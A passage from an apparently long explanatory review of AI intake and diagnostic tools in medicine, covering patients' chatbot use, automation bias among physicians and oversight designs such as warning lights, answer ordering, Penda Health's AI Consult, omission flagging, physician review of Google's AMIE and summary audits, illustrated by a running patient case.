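Chinese figures are higher. 经济观察报's *先问AI再看医生* (2026), an article in a business newspaper, cites an August survey of 1,333 people in which 92.0% had asked AI about an illness or for medical advice and 69.7% took its advice to their doctor. The survey doesn't show that nearly seven in ten people entering a consulting room carry an AI answer with them, as the newspaper concludes, because it counts someone who has done this once the same as someone who does it every time. A year earlier, at the Sichuan hospital, where many patients were farmers, the unexposed physicians guessed that 16% of their patients had used AI before the visit.

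Physicians may not notice every case. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) surveyed Polish adults through social media and found 519 who had used AI before a medical visit. Of these, 82.5% said they had not told a physician, although the survey didn't confirm that they attended the visit. Among those who had not told a physician and had never skipped a visit because of AI, 86.4% feared a negative reaction and 74.9% didn't want to undermine the physician's authority.

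In Sichuan, by contrast, 80.6% of the chatbot users who answered a survey said they had told their physician that they had used it. Patients probably find the subject easier to raise when the link to the chatbot came from the hospital, and those who answer surveys may be more forthcoming than those who don't. Disclosure matters because a doctor who knows an idea came from a chatbot can ask what the patient typed and what they left out.

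### What physicians do with a patient's AI diagnosis

Patients' fear that their doctor will react badly may be exaggerated. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 US adults how their doctor had reacted when they discussed AI information. The most common answer was a collaborative response, at 58.2%, while 5.7% described a dismissive response and 2.7% a defensive one. But all 524 answered, and it's unlikely that all of them had had such a conversation, so some were probably imagining the reaction.

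Some physicians report that the AI information patients bring influences the encounter. Almalki and AlMubarak (2026), in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, surveyed 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia, two-thirds of whom had met a patient using AI for health information in the previous six months. Of those 262 physicians, 52% said the information sometimes influenced the encounter, including the diagnosis, and another 16% said it did so frequently or always. Most also said they spent more time with these patients (79.4%) and found decisions harder (65.7%). The physicians volunteered through social media, and an influence on the encounter could mean anything from an extra explanation to a changed diagnosis.

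Individual accounts include both successes and failures of chatbot advice. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* quotes a Florida internist whose patients have used chatbot conversations to justify stopping cholesterol drugs. In *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, a Reddit user reported that several AI systems kept suggesting the same rare diagnosis, but clinicians thought it too unlikely and refused to test for it. It isn't clear from the post who was right. Patients sometimes bring a correct idea, and in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 11 of 115 respondents credited AI with some contribution to a formal diagnosis.

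*Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch, 2026) is a registered field experiment that might measure how often physicians adopt a wrong diagnosis from a patient's chatbot, which the evidence above does not. It randomly assigns between 288 and 960 physicians in online consultations to simulated patients, played by language models, who bring a diagnosis from AI, a suggestion from a friend of a friend, or neither.

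The version with the friend helps separate the effect of hearing a diagnosis from the effect of hearing that AI supplied it. The researchers will compare each physician's diagnosis and recommended care with the correct ones. Data collection was due to end in February 2026, but the registry lists no results. The public entry also doesn't specify whether the suggested diagnosis is right or wrong. The study can measure how often physicians adopt a chatbot's mistake only if the suggestion is wrong.

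## Oversight designs that change what the clinician sees and when

A clinic can decide how its own software presents an intake to the clinician, even though it can't control what a chatbot tells patients at home. Designers have tried putting warnings on doubtful advice, having the doctor answer before the software does, holding some advice back, and combining the output of several tools. Training doctors is not enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who had taken a course on judging AI output still did worse when the advice was wrong.

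### Warning lights

Doctors don't have time to check every recommendation with equal care. A warning light should direct their attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong, so they catch more errors with the same effort.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, studied 72 physicians, all with some AI training. Each physician assessed six written cases and could open ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for any of them. The researchers had planted a serious error in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendation text. The other also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

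According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and give a red light, while three ratings of 99% would give an orange one.

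Physicians who saw the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial with the same format, planted errors lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the lights may have recovered about half the loss. That comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and versions of ChatGPT. The physicians saw the overall accuracy figure and the lights together, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

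The 7.6 points are an average over flawed and sound cases, and a clinic would need to know the effect on each. If the lights had no effect on sound cases, they raised scores on flawed ones by about 15 points. But the trial average would be almost the same if they raised scores on flawed cases by 20 points and lowered them on sound cases by 5 because physicians began to doubt good advice. In a clinic where 10% of the advice is wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by 1.5 points and the second would lower it by 2.5. The registration lists a comparison by light colour among the secondary aims, which could help distinguish these patterns.

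A warning light can also make doctors less careful with the advice it doesn't flag. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they had a language model's answer and its sources. When physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if they judged that none of the cited sources supported the model, but 35% of the time if they judged that at least one did. Physicians already persuaded by the model may have been readier to see support, but the size of the drop suggests that a reassuring signal beside wrong advice could be dangerous.

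Some invented numbers show how good a light must be to overcome this effect. Suppose doctors miss 60% of wrong recommendations when there are no lights. With lights, they miss 30% of the wrong recommendations that carry a warning and 90% of those that don't. If *s* is the share of wrong recommendations that the light flags, the share that doctors miss is

0.3*s* + 0.9(1 − *s*) = 0.9 − 0.6*s*

This is below 60% only if *s* is greater than one half, so a light that flags fewer than half of the errors would be worse than no light.

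Intake errors are especially hard for such a light to flag. In the trial, the case description was correct and only the advice was wrong, so the rating models could check the advice against the description. In Ruth's case, they would get a summary that reports swelling in both legs and doesn't mention the flight. All three would probably rate heart failure as a reasonable diagnosis, and their agreement would make her doctor more confident in the mistake.

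### Doctor first or software first

A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the software's list has something to compare the list with, which should weaken anchoring. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared diagnosing before seeing the software's list with diagnosing after, in 70 US physicians, almost all of them internists. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had given special instructions.

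In one group, physicians saw the software's diagnoses and next steps before writing their own. In the other, they answered first, using ordinary references such as Google or PubMed, then saw the software's analysis and could revise their answers. The software also produced a table showing where it and the physician agreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the software's analysis first and 82% when they saw it after writing their own answers. Those initial answers, written without the software, averaged 75%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Physicians who saw the software's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to a treatment decision.

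These results don't show which order is safer when the software is wrong, because the researchers planted no errors. The software scored 87% alone, so seeing its answer early was mostly an advantage. Even so, in 8% of the cases in the doctor-first group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after the doctor saw the software's analysis.

Other studies in which the AI gave wrong advice lend some support to letting the doctor answer first. In Xu and colleagues' study of skin conditions, physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own. But in Rosbach and colleagues' study, wrong AI estimates still overturned some correct judgements that pathology experts had made at least two weeks before seeing the AI's. The experts had probably forgotten their first estimates by then, so a diagnosis written down a minute before seeing the AI's might hold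 up better.

Everett and colleagues also found that when the physician answered first, the software often repeated the physician's diagnoses, although they had instructed it to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the software's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the physician-first cases and 3% of the software-first cases. Software that repeats a physician's wrong diagnosis can't correct it, and the agreement may make the physician more certain.

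The echo arose because physicians pasted their answers into the same chat as the case. Intake software can easily avoid this because it makes its list before the doctor sees the patient. The clinic could then hide the list until the doctor has entered a diagnosis. But the list might still echo what the patient believed, and the doctor would usually have read the summary before entering a diagnosis.

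Answering first may also take longer. Cases took an average of 688 seconds in the doctor-first group and 631 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds and statistically significant. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, that would add about half an hour a day.

Software can also make suggestions while the doctor is still asking the patient questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports signs of overreliance in a test of a voice-based version. These suggestions could prompt a missing question about travel, but they could also steer the doctor's questions towards a wrong diagnosis.

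### Software that checks the clinician's entries

Clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, record their own judgment about real patients before software comments on it. Most are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. As they type the history, test orders, diagnosis and treatment into the record, a program called AI Consult sends each completed section to GPT-4o for review. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can leave the entry unchanged.

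In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to colleagues who didn't. Penda had in effect assigned clinicians at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the written records of a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, or one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14.

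Errors in the history fell most, by 32%. The reviewers judged the record and not the conversation, so the tool may have led clinicians to ask more questions or only to write down more of the answers. Two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The alerts made little difference at first. During the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as among clinicians whose alerts the software recorded but didn't display. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors that month were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Some clinicians weren't seeing the alerts because the system was slow, and others disregarded them. Penda sped up the software, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, and showed clinicians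 how their record of resolving alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%.

Penda also had to make the alerts less sensitive. Early versions gave a red alert for any gap in the history, and clinicians would have had to change their note-taking too much to act on all of them. With so many alerts, clinicians may start to ignore them. A higher threshold reduces that risk, but the software then misses some of the unasked questions that matter most for intake errors.

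Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last alert about the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. The colours did separate riskier visits from safer ones, but a green alert did not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

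The study also includes cases where an alert might have prevented harm. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened in the first weeks, when alerts didn't always appear on the screen, and it isn't clear whether the clinician saw these alerts. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the software generated red alerts that nobody could see.

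*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of nearly the same tool, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. Failures included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

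A panel of Kenyan family physicians again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group. Higher-rated decisions may have little effect on short-term outcomes because most patients in primary care recover anyway. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. It judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate, and those alerts could themselves have introduced errors. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4% of cases. Since most of the alerts were sound, the clinicians' usual mistake was probably to disregard good advice. Unlike in the first study, the clinicians received no extra incentives to act on the alerts.

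The tool's language model cost four US cents per patient. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups, so this design may not have to lengthen visits. The visits may also have been shorter because clinicians were under less pressure to resolve every alert.

AI Consult is the best-tested design here, but it reviews what the clinician types and has no separate account from the patient. If Ruth's doctor examined her and typed "left calf swollen", such a tool could flag the diagnosis of heart failure before she went home. But if the doctor copied "both legs" from the intake summary, the record would be consistent and the tool would have nothing to flag. Korom and colleagues describe three safety incidents in which AI Consult could not have changed the outcome, because the clinician had never entered the necessary detail or the patient had left too early.

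### Holding advice back

Ly and colleagues found that doctors ordered fewer tests for lung clots when a triage note mentioned heart failure. They propose that such notes give the symptoms without a diagnosis, which would leave the doctor no diagnosis in the note to anchor on. Ruth's doctor would read about breathlessness and swollen legs, but not "heart failure". This would remove one source of error, but the note would still contain the wrong fact about her legs.

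That study included no test of a note with the diagnosis removed. Removing it would probably have done little harm to those patients, because they all had heart failure in their records already and their doctors could look it up. It would do more harm where the intake tool's diagnosis is right and the doctor wouldn't have thought of it.

K Health's software at Cedars-Sinai withholds advice only when the patient's chance of needing an emergency department is neither clearly low nor clearly high. Zeltzer and colleagues explain that this preserves the physician's independent judgement when the software's predictions may be less useful.

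Withholding the software's advice in uncertain visits is sensible, but the effect on errors is unknown. Zeltzer and colleagues excluded the visits in which the software withheld its advice, about a fifth of those with complete records, and analysed 461 of the others. To learn whether withholding helps, K Health would have to show the advice in a random half of the uncertain visits and compare physicians' decisions with and without it.

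Even with the rule, reviewers judged the software's recommendations potentially harmful in 2.8% of the 461 visits analysed (about 13), and the physicians' final decisions potentially harmful in 4.6%. They rated the software's recommendations optimal more often than the physicians' decisions (77.1% against 67.1%). K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped with the scoring, knowing which recommendations came from the software. The comparison also leaves out the visits in which the software's confidence was lowest.

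Harada and colleagues' 2021 trial suggests a different rule, under which software would hide its list when the chance that it contains the right diagnosis is below the trial's rough break-even rate of 41%. K Health's rule instead uses uncertainty about the need for emergency care, but the software may misjudge a patient's condition even when the patient clearly does not need an emergency department.

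Both rules depend on the software detecting when it is likely to be wrong, but an error in the interview can make it confident in a wrong answer. Without the flight and the sore calf, Ruth's answers describe a fairly ordinary case of suspected heart failure, and K Health's rule might well classify her as clearly not needing an emergency department. Her doctor would then see the full list, with heart failure at the top.

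### Combining several tools

Pooling diagnoses from several programs should help if they make different mistakes, because one may list a disease that another missed. *Effects of Combinational Use of Additional Differential Diagnostic Generators* (Harada, 2023) tested this on the records of 103 patients at a Japanese hospital. All had used the intake tool AI Monshin as outpatients and were admitted within 30 days. The tool's list of ten diagnoses contained the right one for 46% of them.

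Two physicians independently entered key points from each intake history into two other diagnosis programs, without looking at the intake tool's list. The researchers then combined the three lists in different ways.

| List shown | Longest possible list | Contained the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Intake tool alone | 10 | 46% |
| All three lists added together | 30 | 65% |
| New top ten, weighted by rank | 10 | 52% |
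| Only diagnoses on all three lists | 10 | 14% |

Adding the lists together worked best, partly because a longer list has more chances to be right. The weighted version is a fairer test of pooling, since it is no longer than the original. It gives each diagnosis a score:

score = 1/rank on list A + 1/rank on list B + 1/rank on list C

A diagnosis scores zero for any list that omits it. Suppose the three programs rank Ruth's embolism eighth, second and second, giving it a score of 0.125 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 1.125. If heart failure is first on one list, fourth on another and missing from the third, it scores 1.25. Heart failure stays at the top of the combined list, but the embolism moves from eighth place on the first program's list to second, where a hurried doctor is more likely to see it.

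The gain from 46% to 52% was borderline statistically significant. A weighted list from two programs reached 54%, slightly better than one from three, perhaps because one of the extra programs was much weaker than the others.

The study didn't test how doctors would use any of these lists. If the 2021 trial's estimates held, showing doctors the original list for 1,000 such patients would add about 9 correct diagnoses on balance. The weighted list would add 21 and the long one 46. The last figure is doubtful because it depends on doctors using a list of 30 diagnoses, at most a few of them right, as well as they use a list of ten. A long list also takes more time to read and may lead to unnecessary tests.

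The most useful finding may be that agreement between programs predicted accuracy. The intake tool's list contained the right diagnosis in 20% of cases when it shared no diagnoses with one other program's list, and in 78% when it shared five. Software could use the amount of overlap to decide when to show a warning or hide its list, since 20% is well below the 41% threshold. That would take the reader less effort than a list of 30, though nobody has tried it on doctors.

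But all three programs worked from the same intake history. Pooling their answers can correct a poor ranking based on accurate facts, but it can't supply a fact the history left out. Without the flight or the sore calf, the other two programs would probably not have put Ruth's embolism second. To use agreement among the programs to check the interview, a clinic would need a second source of facts, such as the patient's medical record or a few questions from a nurse.

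### Effects and costs compared

| Design | Setting | Measured effect on errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning lights on advice | Written cases, half with planted errors | Scores 7.6 points higher across all cases | Three extra model ratings for each recommendation; possible distrust of sound advice |
| Software answers first | Written cases, no planted errors | Scores 9.9 points higher than without software; protection against wrong advice untested | Greater risk of anchoring |
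| Doctor answers first | Written cases, no planted errors | Scores 6.8 points higher than without software; protection against wrong advice untested | About 1 to 1.5 minutes more per case than software first; software may echo the doctor |
| AI Consult, 2025 study | Real patients in Nairobi | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Visits 3.4 minutes longer; coaching to get clinicians to respond |
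| AI Consult, 2026 trial | Real patients in and around Nairobi | Better-rated diagnoses and plans; no clear change in treatment failure | Four US cents per patient; 4.2% of reviewed red alerts unsafe or inappropriate |
| Symptoms without a diagnosis | Proposal based on records of real emergency visits | Untested | Loss of correct suggestions |
| Withholding advice in uncertain cases | Real virtual visits at Cedars-Sinai | Not measured | No diagnosis suggestions in about a fifth of visits |
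| Pooling three diagnosis lists | Intake histories of real patients, no doctors tested | Right diagnosis listed for 65% instead of 46%, or 52% with a list of ten | Up to 30 diagnoses to read; extra data entry |

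## Oversight designs that check the summary against its source

To catch a mistake in the intake history, a clinic needs a source to compare the summary with, a person or program to make the comparison, and enough time to act on the result before the clinician decides. Warning lights, hidden lists and pooled diagnoses can't correct such a mistake.

Ruth's transcript would reveal both mistakes in her summary, but her doctor has a few minutes and no particular reason to look through it.

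| Design | What it compares | Evidence that it reduces errors |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the source | Each statement in the summary with the passage behind it | Untested |
| Software that looks for missing facts | The whole source with the summary | Simulation only: more omissions reached the reader, but the edited summaries were no more complete |
| Physician review after the chat | A draft note and plan with the transcript | Simulation only: review was fairly quick, but edits did not reliably improve the diagnosis |
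| Patient confirmation | A recap with what the patient knows | Untested |
| Incident reports and audits | Past summaries with their sources | Untested as a way to reduce errors |

None of the studies below shows one of these designs reducing errors in live care.

### Links to the source

NYU Langone now links every fact in its AI summaries to the original note. It plans a randomised trial in which only some clinicians will have the summary tool, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The trial should show whether the tool improves notes and saves time, but it can't isolate the effect of the links unless some clinicians get the tool without them.

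Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested an interface in which the reader can click on any sentence of a summary to open the original note beside it, with the matching sentence highlighted and scrolled into view. The 46 clinicians and medical students who tried it on invented patients gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. Two of the three researchers work at the company Abstractive Health. The researchers did not count how many errors the participants caught, and participants chose which sentences to inspect.

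The software converts each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, then matches each summary sentence to the closest one in the note. If their similarity is at least 0.70 out of a maximum of 1, it labels the summary sentence "verified". But similar sentences can contradict each other. "Both legs are swollen" and "only the left leg is swollen" share most of their words, and this kind of check could well accept one as support for the other. In Ruth's case, the link might open her "yes" to the question about swollen legs, which seems to confirm the summary. Her doctor would find the mistake only by reading on to her remark about her left leg.

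Links don't help the doctor find the flight, because each link starts from a sentence in the summary and no sentence mentions travel. The doctor might come across the flight after following a link to a nearby message. Links could even mislead, because a reader who checks five statements and finds all five supported may assume that the summary is also complete.

A link also doesn't show the reader which statements need checking, as *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out about the citations in ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM. A careful reader therefore has to check everything, which takes time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the content, but they saved no time overall because they still had to verify the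 whole draft.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, from Duke University's health system, is the best trial of a tool with links to the source. Gao, Balu and colleagues asked 20 clinicians and other staff to complete ten realistic tasks each, such as preparing a case for a cancer meeting. They did half the tasks with the patient record alone and half with Scout, which searches the record and attaches a citation to each claim. Scout cut the average time from 9.7 minutes to 6.0. Physicians who didn't know which method had produced each answer scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and relevance. The trial ruled out the possibility that Scout lowered any of these scores by more than half a point out of ten.

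A pilot study of linked summaries for heart failure patients, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, also found faster work with no loss of accuracy. These results are reassuring about tools with links. But Gao and colleagues compared Scout with the record alone, not with a version of Scout without citations, so their trial can't show whether the citations helped doctors catch any errors. A direct test would plant errors in a summary, give links to only half the doctors, and count the errors each group missed.

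### Software that looks for missing facts

To find a missing fact, a program has to start from the source and identify what the summary should have included. *OmitEHR* does this for summaries of hospital stays, using past summaries written by clinicians to determine what matters.

The researchers took 5,000 stays at one academic hospital and had GPT-5-mini label each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes by whether the clinician's own summary reflected it. They then trained a smaller model to predict those labels. For a new stay, the model ranks every sentence in the notes by importance. A language model checks whether the AI summary covers each of the top 100, and the software flags those it doesn't cover:

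flagged sentences = 100 highest-ranked sentences in the source − those the summary covers

Given two sentences from the same stay, only one of which was reflected in a clinician's summary, the model ranked that sentence higher about 83% of the time. GPT-5-mini, asked directly to judge importance, did so 81% of the time. Both figures depend on labels that agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians.

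The top 100 contained about 52% of the sentences labelled as important, so the software never checked the rest. Much of this gap comes from the limit of 100, since the average test stay had about 595 sentences, about 220 of them labelled important. Many of those sentences probably repeat the same facts, so the software probably misses a smaller share of the facts than of the sentences.

Two clinicians then reviewed the ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 AI summaries. At least one of them considered 141 of the 250 flags (56%) to be meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71 (28%). When a language model did the ranking instead, the figures were 33% and 7%. In 24 of the 25 summaries, the new method found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. Each check took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 US cents.

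The review measured how many flags were right but not how many omissions the software missed, because that would have required the clinicians to read every record in full. Each flag came with a short AI-written explanation of its context, which may have made the flag more persuasive. The researchers included no deliberately false flags to test for this, and they didn't give the flags to doctors who were treating patients.

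A model trained on old summaries will also learn to treat recent travel as unimportant if the hospital's doctors seldom write it down. The version of PreA trained on real consultations had a similar problem.

*CARE* tested what readers do with such flags. The software marks unsupported sentences in the summary in red and important sentences missing from it in blue. It scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely the summary is to have left it out, and flags the sentence only if both scores pass their cut-offs. The researchers set the cut-offs using labelled documents so that the software should miss no more than 15% of true omissions on average. This guarantee holds only for documents like the labelled ones, and it depends on who labelled them. For notes on doctor–patient conversations, the software missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's standard and 21.0% by another's.

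Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with the software's flags. With the flags, the share of true omissions that came to the clinician's attention rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. This measure counts any omission that the clinician highlighted or the software flagged, even if the clinician did nothing about the flag. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be chance.

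The edited summaries are closer to what matters for patients. An automated check found that clinicians filled in omissions to a similar degree with and without the flags. They also corrected unsupported sentences about as often whether or not the software had marked them. With three readers, the study could easily miss a modest benefit, but it gives no sign that flags improve summaries. Each review took more than 11 minutes in both groups, compared with the 15 seconds that specialists in PreA's trial spent on a report.

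Intake summaries may suit this approach better than hospital records. A chat like the one at Cedars-Sinai has 25 answers, so software could check all of them against the summary without ranking them. *CARE* had to flag 62% to 72% of source sentences in longer records to meet its target, compared with 29% in conversations. A program that checked every answer would have a good chance of flagging Ruth's remark about her flight, which is in the transcript.

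No program of this kind can flag a fact that the interview never collected, because the formula above flags only facts from the source. If Ruth had taken the same flight but the software had never asked about her leg, and she had mentioned neither the flight nor the leg, the summary would match the transcript and pass the check. To find that gap, the software would need a different source, such as the patient's record or a list of questions that every breathless patient should answer.

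### A physician who reads the chat afterwards

In Boston, a physician watched every AMIE chat live. Google has also tested a version called guardrailed AMIE, in which the physician reads the chat later (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). Guardrailed AMIE takes the history but must not tell the patient what is wrong or what to do. A second program screens each reply for individual medical advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the chat, the software drafts a message to the patient and a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan.

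A physician then sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. They can edit the note and the message, and must either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis until the physician has decided.

The researchers tested the system with actors playing patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each actor also went through the same scenario with an early-career doctor and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who had to follow the same rules. Experienced primary care physicians reviewed all the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and other physicians rated the results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study and employed all the authors.

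AMIE took the fullest histories, covering on average 64% of the ten warning signs listed as worth asking about in each scenario, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. The reviewing physician could not find answers to the remaining questions in the transcript, though even a good doctor would not be expected to ask about all ten signs.

The physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. Their edits to the note improved the diagnosis in 4 cases and made it worse in 13. Edits to notes written by human clinicians improved the diagnosis in 12 cases when doctors wrote the notes and in 10 when nurse practitioners and physician assistants wrote them.

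AMIE's diagnoses left less room for improvement, since the first was correct in 82% of cases, compared with 53% and 63% for the two groups of clinicians. When most drafts are right, a reviewer who changes something has more chances to do harm than good. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest that the reviewers and raters may have imagined different clinical settings, and note that the reviewers had no training in the task. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a physician's signature is a safeguard. The independent physicians considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the 60 AMIE cases, and in 26 they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly.

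The reviewers did better with invented or misremembered details, which the researchers found in AMIE's notes at a rate of 12.5%, no worse than in the clinicians' notes. In one case, AMIE's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. The missing fact distorted the reasoning built on it, as the error in Ruth's summary did. Vedadi and colleagues write that reviewers consistently corrected such errors. This is a qualitative judgement, not a miss rate, but it contrasts with Biro and colleagues' simulation, where physicians missed two-thirds of the planted errors. Having the transcript beside the note may have helped the reviewers, and so may the instruction to act as if they were responsible for the patient.

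Missed urgency was harder to fix. Reviewers often added advice to seek a higher level of care, but the raters still found several cases, both AMIE's and the clinicians', where the plan should have included that advice and didn't.

Reviewing a case took a physician about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultation times come from an earlier study, so the saving is approximate. AMIE's notes took slightly more time to review than the clinicians' notes, probably because they were much longer. In interviews, reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding and asked for more ways to act, such as phoning the patient or ordering a test.

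Reading the chat later also makes the patient wait. If Ruth finished her chat in the evening and a physician opened it the next afternoon, even a perfect review would come too late for same-day assessment. A clinic could review urgent cases first, but it would identify them by the software's urgency rating, which was wrong in Ruth's case.

### Asking the patient

In these designs, only the patient can supply information that isn't in the transcript. Ruth, for example, knows about her flight whether or not anyone asked. Guardrailed AMIE, like the Boston version, ends its interview with a recap for the patient to confirm.

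As in Boston, though, the software writes its note only after the patient has confirmed the recap, so the physician reads a text that the patient has not approved. A clinic could fix this by showing the patient the same text that the physician will see, but that text would have to be written in words both can follow.

Even then, patients may not catch everything. Ruth might read "swelling of both legs" on her phone and let it pass, since she did say her legs were swollen. A patient who believes their chest pain is reflux will confirm a summary that calls it reflux. But patients have found serious errors in AI-written notes that staff had missed, so their review is probably useful.

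A fairly inexpensive study could measure how much this patient check helps. Researchers could change one fact in each summary, such as "left calf" to "both legs", show it to the patient who had just finished the chat, and count the corrections before restoring the original. They could also compare asking "Is this correct?", which directs attention to what is on the screen, with asking "What else has been different in the past month?", which might bring out the flight.

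### Incident reports and audits

Linking, flagging and reviewing are meant to catch an error before it affects a patient. Monitoring finds errors afterwards, so a clinic can fix or withdraw the software.

Incident reports are the cheapest form of oversight, but they include only the errors that somebody noticed. The false diabetes diagnosis in London was discovered because a nurse questioned it. If staff notice one error in ten, five reports a month mean about 50 errors. If they get used to the software and start noticing only one in twenty-five, the same 50 errors will produce two reports, and the software will seem to have improved when it hasn't.

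Audits avoid this by checking a random sample of summaries against their sources. The sample has to be fairly large. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error, a clinic that checks 20 a month will find none in about two months out of three. It would need to check about 150 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An intake chat takes only a few minutes to read, so a sample of that size is realistic for a large clinic or a group of small ones.

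The measured error rate depends as much on the definition of an error as on the sample. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, all tested on the same 142 consultations. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes failed, depending on the standard. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a product connected to the patient's record would have filled in correctly, lowered the rate to 24.8%.

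The counting method also changes which errors seem most common. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this audit and between 54% and 86% in earlier ones. But when the researchers counted notes instead of errors, they found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the one earlier study that counted the same way. A clinic comparing two products, or this year with last year, should therefore use the same standard and counting method for both.

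The audit also found a type of error that earlier lists of scribe errors did not cover. In one consultation, a clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly retracted the statement, but two of the products recorded the treatment as given. Intake software could make the same mistake with a patient who types "I take aspirin" and a minute later "actually I stopped in May".

Software can do some of the auditing. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) broke 104 summaries into 3,786 separate claims and checked them against patient records with fixed rules for numbers, dates and negations. The checker reached an F1 score of 0.86. It tests only claims that are in a summary, so, like source links, it can't detect what the summary leaves out.

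Automated auditors also raise false alarms. In the Duke study, a language model looked for unsupported claims in Scout's answers. People checked a sample by hand and found that the patient's record supported most of the claims the model had marked as errors. A clinic that reported the model's count as its error rate would overstate the problem, and staff who had to investigate every alarm would soon stop trusting the alarms.

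### What the rules ask for

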